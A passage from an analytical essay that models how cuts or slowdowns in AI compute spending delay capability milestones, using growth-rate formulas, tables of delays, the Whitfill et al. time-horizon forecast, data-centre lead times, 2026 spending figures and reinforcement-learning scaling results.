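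T is the same if capability follows a power law or an S-curve instead of a logarithm, because equal capability means equal effective compute on any measure that always rises with effective compute. We need the logarithm and a value for b only to calculate how much capability is missing in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, in a scenario where AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The lab's compute doubles every six months. If the lab waits six months and then gives research half the usual share of its doubled compute, research gets the same amount it would have had at the start. The lab then reaches every milestone six months late, however strongly research speed depends on compute. So the delay can be independent of the shape of the curve even when AI progress speeds up further progress.

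The slope can still affect an estimate indirectly, through the rate of algorithmic progress paired with it. If the slope is 8 points per tenfold step and methods improve 11-fold a year, as in the earlier pairing, halving compute delays progress by 2.1 months instead of 3.1, provided that methods keep improving at that rate despite the cut.

### Which growth rate to use

G has to be the growth rate of the same quantity that was cut. Published growth rates for "AI compute" range from under 2x to 5x a year because they cover different things, and using the wrong one can triple the calculated delay.

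| What falls to half its planned level | Yearly growth | Time to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5x | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4x | 6.0 months |
| The world's stock of AI compute | 3x | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2x | 10.5 months |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7x | 15.7 months |

The growth rates all come from Epoch AI. *Trends in AI* gives the rate for training runs, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the rate for OpenAI's computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the rates for the world's stock and for the cloud companies.

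The top row applies to a limit on the size of training runs. The second row applies if a developer loses half of all its computers, including those that serve customers, and the third applies to a shock to the world's supply, such as the loss of chip factories. The last two rows measure how long a budget takes to return to its planned size, which is longer than the delay in compute because chips get cheaper in the meantime.

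The 2.2x figure is a growth rate in dollars. Epoch AI describes it as the growth of OpenAI's compute stock, which it put at over $15 billion, but the calculation compares spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 with roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year, so spending that grows 2.2-fold buys about 3.3 times the computing power. If OpenAI's budget fell to half its planned level and then grew at the old rate, its compute would be seven months late, rather than the 10.5 months obtained by treating 2.2x as the growth in computing power. The newer estimates measure the chips, in units of Nvidia's H100, and put OpenAI's fleet at 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later.

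Even the growth rate of training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the ten largest language models at any time grew 5.0x a year between mid-2020 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Halving compute causes a delay of 7.4 months at the low end of that interval and 4.2 months at the high end.

The delay also depends on the growth rate after the cut, which could be lower than before. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and that can't continue indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world's supply. If that supply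 still triples every year, losing half their compute would delay them by 7.6 months instead of six.

### Spending and compute owned

A cut in spending for one year removes much less compute than the percentage suggests, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose its stock is 1 unit and would have grown to 2.2 over the year, which requires purchases of 1.2. If the developer buys half as much, the stock reaches 1.6. That is 27% short of the plan, and the delay is

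ln(2.2/1.6) / ln(2.2) = 0.40 years

or about five months. (Here the stock and the purchases are both in units of computing power, and we ignore wear.) In general, if the developer cancels a fraction p of one year's purchases, its stock at the end of the year falls short by

q = p·(G − 1)/G

Cancelling all of a year's purchases causes a delay of exactly one year. Cancelling half causes a delay of between four and six months at any growth rate up to fourfold, so this result depends less on G than the earlier ones do. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If it had added only half of them, it would have ended the year with 1.06 million instead of 1.74 million, a shortfall of 39% and a delay of just under four months.

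Ignoring wear causes little error while the stock is growing this fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if chips lasted forever. If the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, their share is 79%.

The delay from a 50% cut also depends on whether the cut is measured against the developer's planned purchases or last year's. In this example, half the planned purchases is 0.6 units, which is slightly more than the 0.55 or so the developer bought the year before. If purchases instead fell to half of last year's, the stock would reach only 1.27 and the delay would be 8.3 months.

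What happens next depends on whether the developer returns to its old purchasing plan. The table shows how many months the stock is behind after a first year in which the developer bought half of what it had planned.

| End of year | Purchases return to plan | Stock grows 2.2x a year from its lower level | Purchases stay at half the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
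| 3 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 9.9 |

The middle column shows the one-time cut from the start of this section, after which purchases return to plan. The developer never recovers the missing 0.6 units, but they soon become a tiny part of a much larger stock. In the last column, the developer always buys half as much as planned, so it ends up with close to half the planned stock and the delay rises towards 10.5 months.

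AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises a similar question about a lab that stops making its training runs larger and later resumes. The lab might progress at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been, and the author expects something in between. The answer also determines whether a leading lab that pauses would lose its lead for good. For compute alone, catching up depends on how much the lab spends. To catch up completely in the second year, our developer would have to buy the missing 0.6 units on top of the 2.64 it had planned, or 23% more. The missing units would be cheaper by then, since a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much performance after a year.

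In an exchange about a possible crash in AI stocks, the writer Benjamin Todd pointed out that a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to have an effect, because past investment has already determined much of the coming growth in compute. By then, further advances might have attracted new money. He also noted that share prices can collapse without investment falling much, especially when the investors are big technology companies with steady revenue, though he found this less reassuring now that debt pays for more of the construction.

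### What softens a cut

Total compute can fall by half without the next model's training run shrinking, because that run uses only a small part of the total. The share at OpenAI, as mentioned earlier, was about a tenth. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers.

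A developer might have 100 units of compute, of which 50 serve customers, 45 go to experiments and other research, and 5 train the final model. If it loses 50 units, it can still keep the final run at 5, but customers and research then share 45 units instead of 95, a cut of 53%. If less experimentation puts methods behind by the 5.2 months in the earlier table, but the final run stays at its planned size, the eventual delay is about 2.1 months.

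The developer could also protect its experiments by taking all 50 units from customers, but it would then earn no revenue from those units. How it divides the loss probably depends on whether it is short of money or chips. If it is short of money, it would be least willing to give up the compute that serves paying customers. If it has plenty of money but too few chips, it could limit free use and keep its research going.

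A chip moved from experiments to the final run will also usually complete slightly more operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. This kind of reallocation can hide a slowdown for a while. Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold for another one to two years by giving training a larger share, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

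A developer can also train for longer on fewer chips. With half the chips, a three-month run takes six months to do the same computation, so the model arrives three months late, which is better than a delay of 5.2 months. But doubling a six-month run makes the model six months late, so the developer would do better to train a smaller model on time. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach the longest efficient duration, about nine months, around 2027. Developers may therefore soon be unable to soften a cut this way.

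In a general slump, compute could get cheaper. If a developer's budget and the price of compute both fall by half, the developer can still rent the same amount. The chips already in data centres would still be there, and most of those data centres would have few other uses. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein explains that they are inefficient at general computing and often far from the users that other services need to be near. A company that still had money might then buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and even speed up its research.

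This protection wouldn't last long, because AI data centres may be useful for only three to five years and replacing them takes money. Transformer still predicts that a crash would delay advanced AI overall, because it would scare off the many investors who want conventional returns.

A developer that suffers a cut alone gets no help from falling prices, but it can learn from competitors that still have their compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. They can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. Suppose these techniques make a developer's compute go three times as far. After a 90% cut, it would have the equivalent of 30% of its planned compute, and the delay would be nine months instead of 17 if methods were equally late.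 Even if it knew a competitor's methods perfectly, it would still need to do its own training run, which might take three months. None of this helps if every leading developer suffers the same cut, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

Competitors can also take over the compute that a struggling developer gives up. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. When chips move between companies like this, a severe cut at one may cause little or no delay at the frontier.

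### What makes a cut worse

Fixed commitments can turn a modest budget cut into a severe cut in new compute. OpenAI mostly rents its chips through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Such contracts keep existing chips in use during a slump, but any savings have to come from other spending. Suppose a developer plans to spend $50 billion on compute next year and has already committed $30 billion of it. A 20% cut would take $10 billion from the uncommitted $20 billion. If that $20 billion was meant to pay for expansion, spending on expansion would fall by half.

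Commitments can also fail. Oracle's agreement to supply OpenAI with compute would reportedly require Oracle to borrow another $100 billion over four years. If a supplier with this much debt went bankrupt, its customers could lose data centres they were counting on, even if their own finances were sound.

Prices may also rise when demand stays high. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for supply. At the higher price, a fixed budget rents 23% less compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that alone causes a delay of 2.3 months, although a developer with long contracts at the old price would avoid most of it.

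The formula also assumes that a developer can buy any amount of compute, but the largest training runs need a large cluster. Since August 2024, the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a developer that needs a site of a certain size and falls one doubling short has to wait about seven months, compared with 5.2 months for a doubling of training compute. It might avoid the wait by spreading the run over several sites or by training for longer, but a run that already takes nine months can't be extended much.

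Large sites also make losses uneven. A developer that cancels one of ten small data centres loses a tenth of its planned expansion. If it had put everything into one large site and has to cancel that, it loses all of it, and restarting the project could take years. (The next section covers building times.)

### If a burst bubble left a third of the compute

Suppose an investment bubble bursts in the late 2020s, and by 2031 the largest training runs have a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. This is a 67% cut, whether it happened in one year or built up over several. Suppose also that without the crash, compute would have grown 300-fold over the five years to 2031, or about 3.1-fold a year. Developers in 2031 would then have the training compute they would otherwise have had about a year earlier.

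How long they need to reach the planned 2031 level depends on how fast compute grows from then on.

| Yearly growth in compute after 2031 | Delay, methods on schedule | Delay, methods equally late |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4.9 months | 8.2 months |
| 3.1x | 5.9 months | 11.6 months |
| 1.49x | 8.8 months | 33 months |

The last row assumes that budgets stop growing and that developers gain compute only because chips get cheaper. This seems quite possible after a crash, and perhaps even without one if budgets have become too large to keep multiplying. If methods stay on schedule, the loss is 5.7 ECI points in every row, because it depends on the slope and the size of the cut. The time needed to make it up depends on how fast compute grows, so the same threefold shortfall could cause a delay of five months to almost three years.

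## From slower spending growth to a delay

If spending keeps rising but more slowly than planned, compute falls further behind its planned path every year. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute each year but only doubles it. It reaches the level planned for next year in two years, which is one year late, and the level planned for five years from now in ten, which is five years late. If it had instead lost half its compute once and then kept quadrupling it each year, it would have reached both levels six months late.

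### The growth-cut formula

Let G be the planned yearly growth factor, G′ the lower one, and T the number of years until some milestone on the planned path. (In the last section T was the delay itself; here the delay is D.) The slower path reaches the milestone when

C0·G′^(T + D) = C0·G^T

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

D = T·(ln G/ln G′ − 1)

When growth slows from a factor of G to G′ a year, every milestone takes ln G/ln G′ times as long. Slowing from 4x to 2x a year doubles the time, and slowing from 4x to 3x increases it by 26%.

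| Milestone planned for | One-time cut of 50%, growth stays at 4x | Growth falls from 4x to 3x | Growth falls from 4x to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year from now | 6 months late | 3 months late | 1 year late |
| 2 years | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 5 years | 6 months | 16 months | 5 years |
| 10 years | 6 months | 31 months | 10 years |

A mild growth cut does less harm than a one-time halving over the first two years and far more after that.

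If the slowdown starts s years from now, milestones planned before then arrive on time, and a milestone planned for a later year T is delayed by (T − s)·(ln G/ln G′ − 1). If growth returns to its old rate after L years, the delay stays at L·(1 − ln G′/ln G). For example, doubling spending each year instead of quadrupling it for two years puts a developer permanently one year behind, the same delay as a one-time 75% cut.

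The slope b still cancels if we know when the milestone was due. But if we define the milestone as a level of capability, b helps determine T, and the delay depends on T here, though not after a one-time cut.

### A flat budget

Suppose training compute has been growing 5x a year and better methods have added a factor of 3. The developer then freezes its yearly compute budget, and from that point compute grows only because hardware improves 1.4x a year. (This treats compute as rented. A developer that buys chips and keeps them would see its stock grow faster at first.)

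If methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year instead of 5 × 3 = 15-fold, and progress slows by a factor of ln 15/ln 4.2, or about 1.9. If the rate of algorithmic progress is instead proportional to the growth rate of compute, both slow by a factor of ln 5/ln 1.4, or about 4.8, and the yearly gain from better methods falls from 3x to 1.26x.

| | Before the freeze | Methods keep improving | Methods slow with compute |
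|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 15x a year | 4.2x | 1.8x |
| Time for a tenfold step | 10 months | 19 months | 4 years |
| ECI points a year (12 per tenfold step) | 14 | 7.5 | 3 |
| A milestone planned for two years away | 2 years | 3.8 years | 9.6 years |

With slower spending growth, this choice about methods changes the delay to the two-year milestone from about two years to more than seven. For a one-time halving of compute, the same choice changed the delay only from 3.1 to 5.2 months.

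### A model in which methods depend on compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out the second case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from two equations, whose letters are separate from those used for other formulas above. The first is

Y = F(A·C)

Y is a model's 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better methods, so A·C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how A grows:

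dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is experimental compute, the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. Economists use the same equation for research in general. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. A larger λ means that extra experimental compute helps more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as methods improve. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, A keeps rising but at an ever slower rate. It can grow steadily only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run

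growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor.

The next step is to ask how fast the time horizon grows. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay fixed. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and

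growth of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The argument so far allows ε to change as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out using two trends from 2019–2025. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, and R&D compute also seems to have grown at a steady rate. If both growth rates were constant, ε must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other.

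This is the logarithmic formula again, with the logarithm of time horizon as K. The paper's estimate of ε is 0.454, so a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. That is at the bottom of the 2.8 to 5.5 range implied by the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues examined.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, the logarithm of time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when methods are fixed, and the slope is the same whatever the methods are. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores, and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

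They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, which spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute, allowing a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels didn't explain (shared-slope R² = 0.906).

The points level off somewhat at the top. One likely reason is that the balance between parameters and data in the Llama family improves with model size, much more in the first step up than in the second. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, then replaced the model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached that loss. This raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

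They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the levelling-off remains. The test also bears only on F. Any theory with a constant ε would pass, including one in which methods improve at the same rate however little compute researchers have. The choice between a slowdown of 1.9 and one of 4.8 therefore still depends on the second equation, which the test doesn't address.

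### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by calculating its past ratio to compute growth and applying that ratio to future compute growth. They looked only at OpenAI, the company with the most data on both. For past compute, they combined OpenAI's tax filings with estimates from Epoch AI, left out the cost of serving customers, and converted dollars into FLOP. For future compute, they used OpenAI's projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

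On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach one-month tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because more of the wait falls after the slowdown starts. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches one-month tasks later, which makes T − s larger in the formula for a slowdown that starts after s years. Models reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability sooner, so less of the wait falls in the slow period and the delay is only two years.

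### How well the assumptions hold up

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from steady past growth that compute caused time horizons to grow. Both grew exponentially, but so did much else at OpenAI, including its staff. If compute always grew at about the same rate, past data can't show what happens when it slows. Epoch AI did find that compute for the largest language models grew faster before mid-2020 than the roughly fivefold yearly rate since, but METR's series has too few models from that time to show whether time horizons responded. Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, so their growth doesn't fit a single constant rate.

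Relying on one company adds other problems. Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them, and they assumed that OpenAI spent nothing on inference in 2018 and 2022. Their forecast also covers only OpenAI. If a competitor's compute kept growing at the old rate, the best model available anywhere would be delayed less, or not at all.

The assumption that experimental compute limits progress, and not the number of researchers, looks bold, but relaxing it changes less than one might expect. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the second equation, using estimates for OpenAI by Anson Ho and Whitfill. These give researchers an exponent of 0.67 and compute only 0.33, with λ/β at 0.95. OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Researchers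 matter a great deal in this version, but their number grows so slowly that they contribute little to the yearly gain. (Neither version allows AI systems that do research to take over from compute as the driver of progress.)

The same estimates give a middle case for the flat budget. If hiring continues at 1.6x a year while compute growth drops from 5x to 1.4x, progress slows by a factor of about 3.3. Here better methods contribute about 2.2x a year before the freeze, not 3x, so this factor isn't exactly comparable with the factors of 1.9 and 4.8. A company that froze its compute budget would probably also hire more slowly, which would move the result back towards 4.8.

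A second appendix drops the assumption that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute. The proportional rule remains exact if C and E grow at the same rate, or if E's share equals λ/β times C's share. Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible. The second is hard to accept because, with λ/β near 1, it requires a roughly even split between training and experiments, whereas final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If training compute starts at a tenth of the total and grows 5x a year while experimental compute grows 3x, the proportional rule understates horizon growth by about 15%. A developer could therefore soften a slowdown for a while by letting experimental compute grow more slowly than training compute.

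The forecast changes most when the levelling-off is treated as real. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve in which ε falls as compute rises, which raised the R² to 0.972. With this curve, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Falling returns mean that each level of capability requires more compute, so more of the increase in compute is still to come when growth slows. The main forecast is a lower bound on the delay if ε is constant or falling, and an upper bound if returns to compute are rising.

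### How quickly methods would slow down

The proportional rule describes the long run, after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the new growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months when compute is growing at its recent pace, and slightly longer in a slowdown. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post on compute growth, thought it would take much longer. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if compute and staff stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to make better use of what they had.

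We can express this disagreement as a difference in the value of β in the second equation. If E stops growing, the growth rate of A halves after 1/(β·x) years, where x is its initial growth rate. If A initially triples each year, x is ln 3, or about 1.1, and with β = 1 the growth rate halves after 11 months. A halving time of two to three years implies a β of roughly 0.3 to 0.45.

The next table applies this to the flat budget and shows how many years each milestone takes when λ is set so that fivefold growth in compute sustains threefold progress in methods.

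| Planned for | Methods keep improving | Slow adjustment (β = 0.4) | Faster adjustment (β = 1) | Immediate adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| 5 years | 9.4 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 23.9 |

So even if methods depend entirely on compute, the factor of 4.8 is too pessimistic for the first few years. The adjustment takes years because compute grows slowly after the freeze. A slowdown would also be hard to recognise at first. The reader expected that if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, since developers also need time to learn how to do much larger training runs.

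### Why growth might slow

A developer can't multiply its compute tenfold as quickly at $100 billion as it could at $100 million. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that this alone will slow the growth of compute. Their best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
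|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are uncertain and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. They would probably rather pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times therefore delay the next investment.

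If OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.2x a year from $15 billion in 2025, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay that to about 2035. A rough reconstruction gives the same date. The increase requires 5.3 rounds of 2.2x growth. If a round takes one year at the start and lengthens by a year for each tenfold increase in spending, the average round takes 1.9 years and spending reaches $1 trillion in about ten years. By then, it is growing only about 1.3x a year.

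This could be wrong in several ways. Investors might not need to wait for a product if benchmarks became a good guide to economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a national project could pay to speed up construction. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes up to two years. Edelman and Ho allow that the effect might be half as large, which moves the trillion-dollar date in the reconstruction to about 2033. They are confident only that lead times will slow growth to some extent.

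Later evidence suggests that data centres are less of an obstacle than Edelman and Ho thought. In November, Epoch AI (2025) reported that developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. Edelman and Ho had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in its 2026 list of data centres, Epoch AI expects it to become the world's largest at the start of 2028. Building data centres faster does not relieve the separate constraint of chip factories.

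Epoch AI's publications reach different conclusions. *AI 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute and investment will likely continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons it might not. In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), success in automating work brings in more money for compute. Edelman and Ho note that the model's optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, and call the prediction dubious. The model calculates what an ideal planner with perfect foresight would do, and investors have no such foresight. But it includes the effect of AI progress on investment, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out by taking the path of compute as given. If time horizons kept growing until 2028, OpenAI might find it easy to raise more money than it had planned.

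### Forecasts of slower growth

Nesov expects money to limit the growth of training compute. He calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55x a year, while their cost grows 2.35x. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He finds the first figure just about plausible, but the second only if AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops rising, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, at 1.4x a year. Training compute would have risen about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. Nesov also expects developers to run short of natural text around the same time, so the later increase would probably add less capability.

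One commenter objected that chip designers' profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, making compute cheaper. Nesov replied that removing margins of up to 60% of a system's cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because it can happen only once. Another reader estimated compute growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3x a year and chips improving 1.2x a year. Together these give growth of nearly 1.6x a year and a slowdown by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.8 using Nesov's figures.

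The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts instead from the world's supply of chips. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that global compute will grow 2.25x a year until December 2027. The leading company's compute grows 3.4x a year, as long as its share of the total also grows 1.5x a year.

The group's newer work apparently expects slower growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which says it follows that work, has the yearly growth of global AI compute falling from 3.4x historically to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031. The main cause is a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Global capacity still rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. (Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more operations per watt, so computing power would rise further than that.)

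When growth slows gradually, there is no single G′, so we calculate the total growth over the whole period and how long the old rate would have taken to produce it. If the yearly factor falls smoothly from 2.2 to 1.25 over five years, compute rises about 12.5-fold, close to Europe 2031's increase. Steady growth of 2.2x would have achieved that in 3.2 years, so by 2031 compute is 1.8 years behind where the old rate would have put it. Each further year at 1.25x adds almost nine months to the delay.

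Nesov's forecast and Europe 2031's therefore both end with compute growing 1.25–1.4x a year, although one assumes that money runs out and the other that machines do. They differ more in when growth slows. In Nesov's forecast, growth continues at full speed until 2028 and then slows abruptly, whereas in Europe 2031's the slowdown has already begun. Europe 2031's forecast therefore implies more delay for milestones due before about 2029.

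### Spending so far in 2026

Spending shows no slowdown yet. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's R&D spending rose about 2.5-fold, from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025. That includes salaries, but $10.6 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute. The largest cloud companies had $156.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected $155.1 billion in February, and its trend would bring spending to $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027.

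OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. In September 2025 it projected spending of $115 billion through 2029 (Fortune, 2025). That figure must be net of revenue, because OpenAI's total costs in 2025 alone were about $34 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). A later revision adds $111 billion to the company's expected cash use through 2030 and puts the cost of training and running models at $665 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026) gives a similar total.

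The higher plan still contains a slowdown. The Decoder reported that OpenAI expects to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If the total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for 2028 through 2030, which implies that spending would grow only 1.3x a year after doubling in 2027. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, compute growth would fall from 2.8x to 1.8x a year. Under the proportional rule, time horizons would then grow about 40% more slowly than in 2027. The slowdown begins around 2028, as it did in the projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, so 2026 spending can't yet confirm or refute their forecast. Companies also tend to give vague figures for distant years and revise them often, and OpenAI's last revision was a large increase.

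A lack of demand doesn't seem to be the constraint at present. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3–4x. This gap should make it easier to raise money for more chips, but in the short run it also means that serving customers competes with experiments for existing chips.

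Planned construction suggests that growth in computing capacity at the largest site may slow. That capacity has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3x a year. On Epoch AI's list, it rises from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, at Colossus 2, to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Hyperion, or 2.2x a year. Companies may still announce larger sites, but building one can take up to two years, so most of what will open by January 2028 should already be under way. If the largest training runs grew only as fast as the largest site, a drop from 3.3x to 2.2x would make each new level of training compute take nearly one and a half times as long to reach.

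## When compute goes to reinforcement learning and inference

The delays calculated so far treat all training compute alike, with one slope for capability against the logarithm of compute. That was reasonable until about September 2024. Until then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later stages together. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks with scored outcomes, such as maths problems with known answers. The resulting reasoning models also use far more inference compute.

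A formula for capability now needs at least three terms:

K = a + b_P·log10(P) + b_R·log10(R) + b_I·log10(I)

P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute and I is the inference compute spent on each task. The three slopes differ, and a developer pays for P and R once per model but for I every time someone uses the model.

### What reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI later put relative figures on the unlabelled compute axis of its o1 training chart. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses them to confirm that the axis covers a factor of 100. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised o1's accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 0.69 to the log-odds of a correct answer for RL and about 1.39 for inference. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same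 gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The results from o3's launch were similar. Over four tenfold steps in RL compute, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 0.76 in log-odds per step. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with roughly a third of the tokens. Ord finds the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so the saving fits the rule only if RL compute also rose tenfold.

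Ord's original October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also compares RL with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute. Ord calculates that for a model like xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 GPUs, this would require five new data centres for every GPU in the existing one. The million-fold figure is very uncertain because it combines two rough ratios. If RL needed 1.5 tenfold steps for each step of inference instead of two, the factor would be about 30,000.

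The straight line on o1's chart also has to end somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying where. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share it solved, s, followed an S-curve in RL compute C:

s = s0 + (A − s0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

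Here s0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model achieves 10% of the possible gain at a third of Cmid, 90% at three times Cmid and 99% at ten times. Most of the gain comes within one tenfold increase in compute, and the next tenfold increase adds much less.

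In the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the score levelled off near 0.65. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run had predicted 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data had predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

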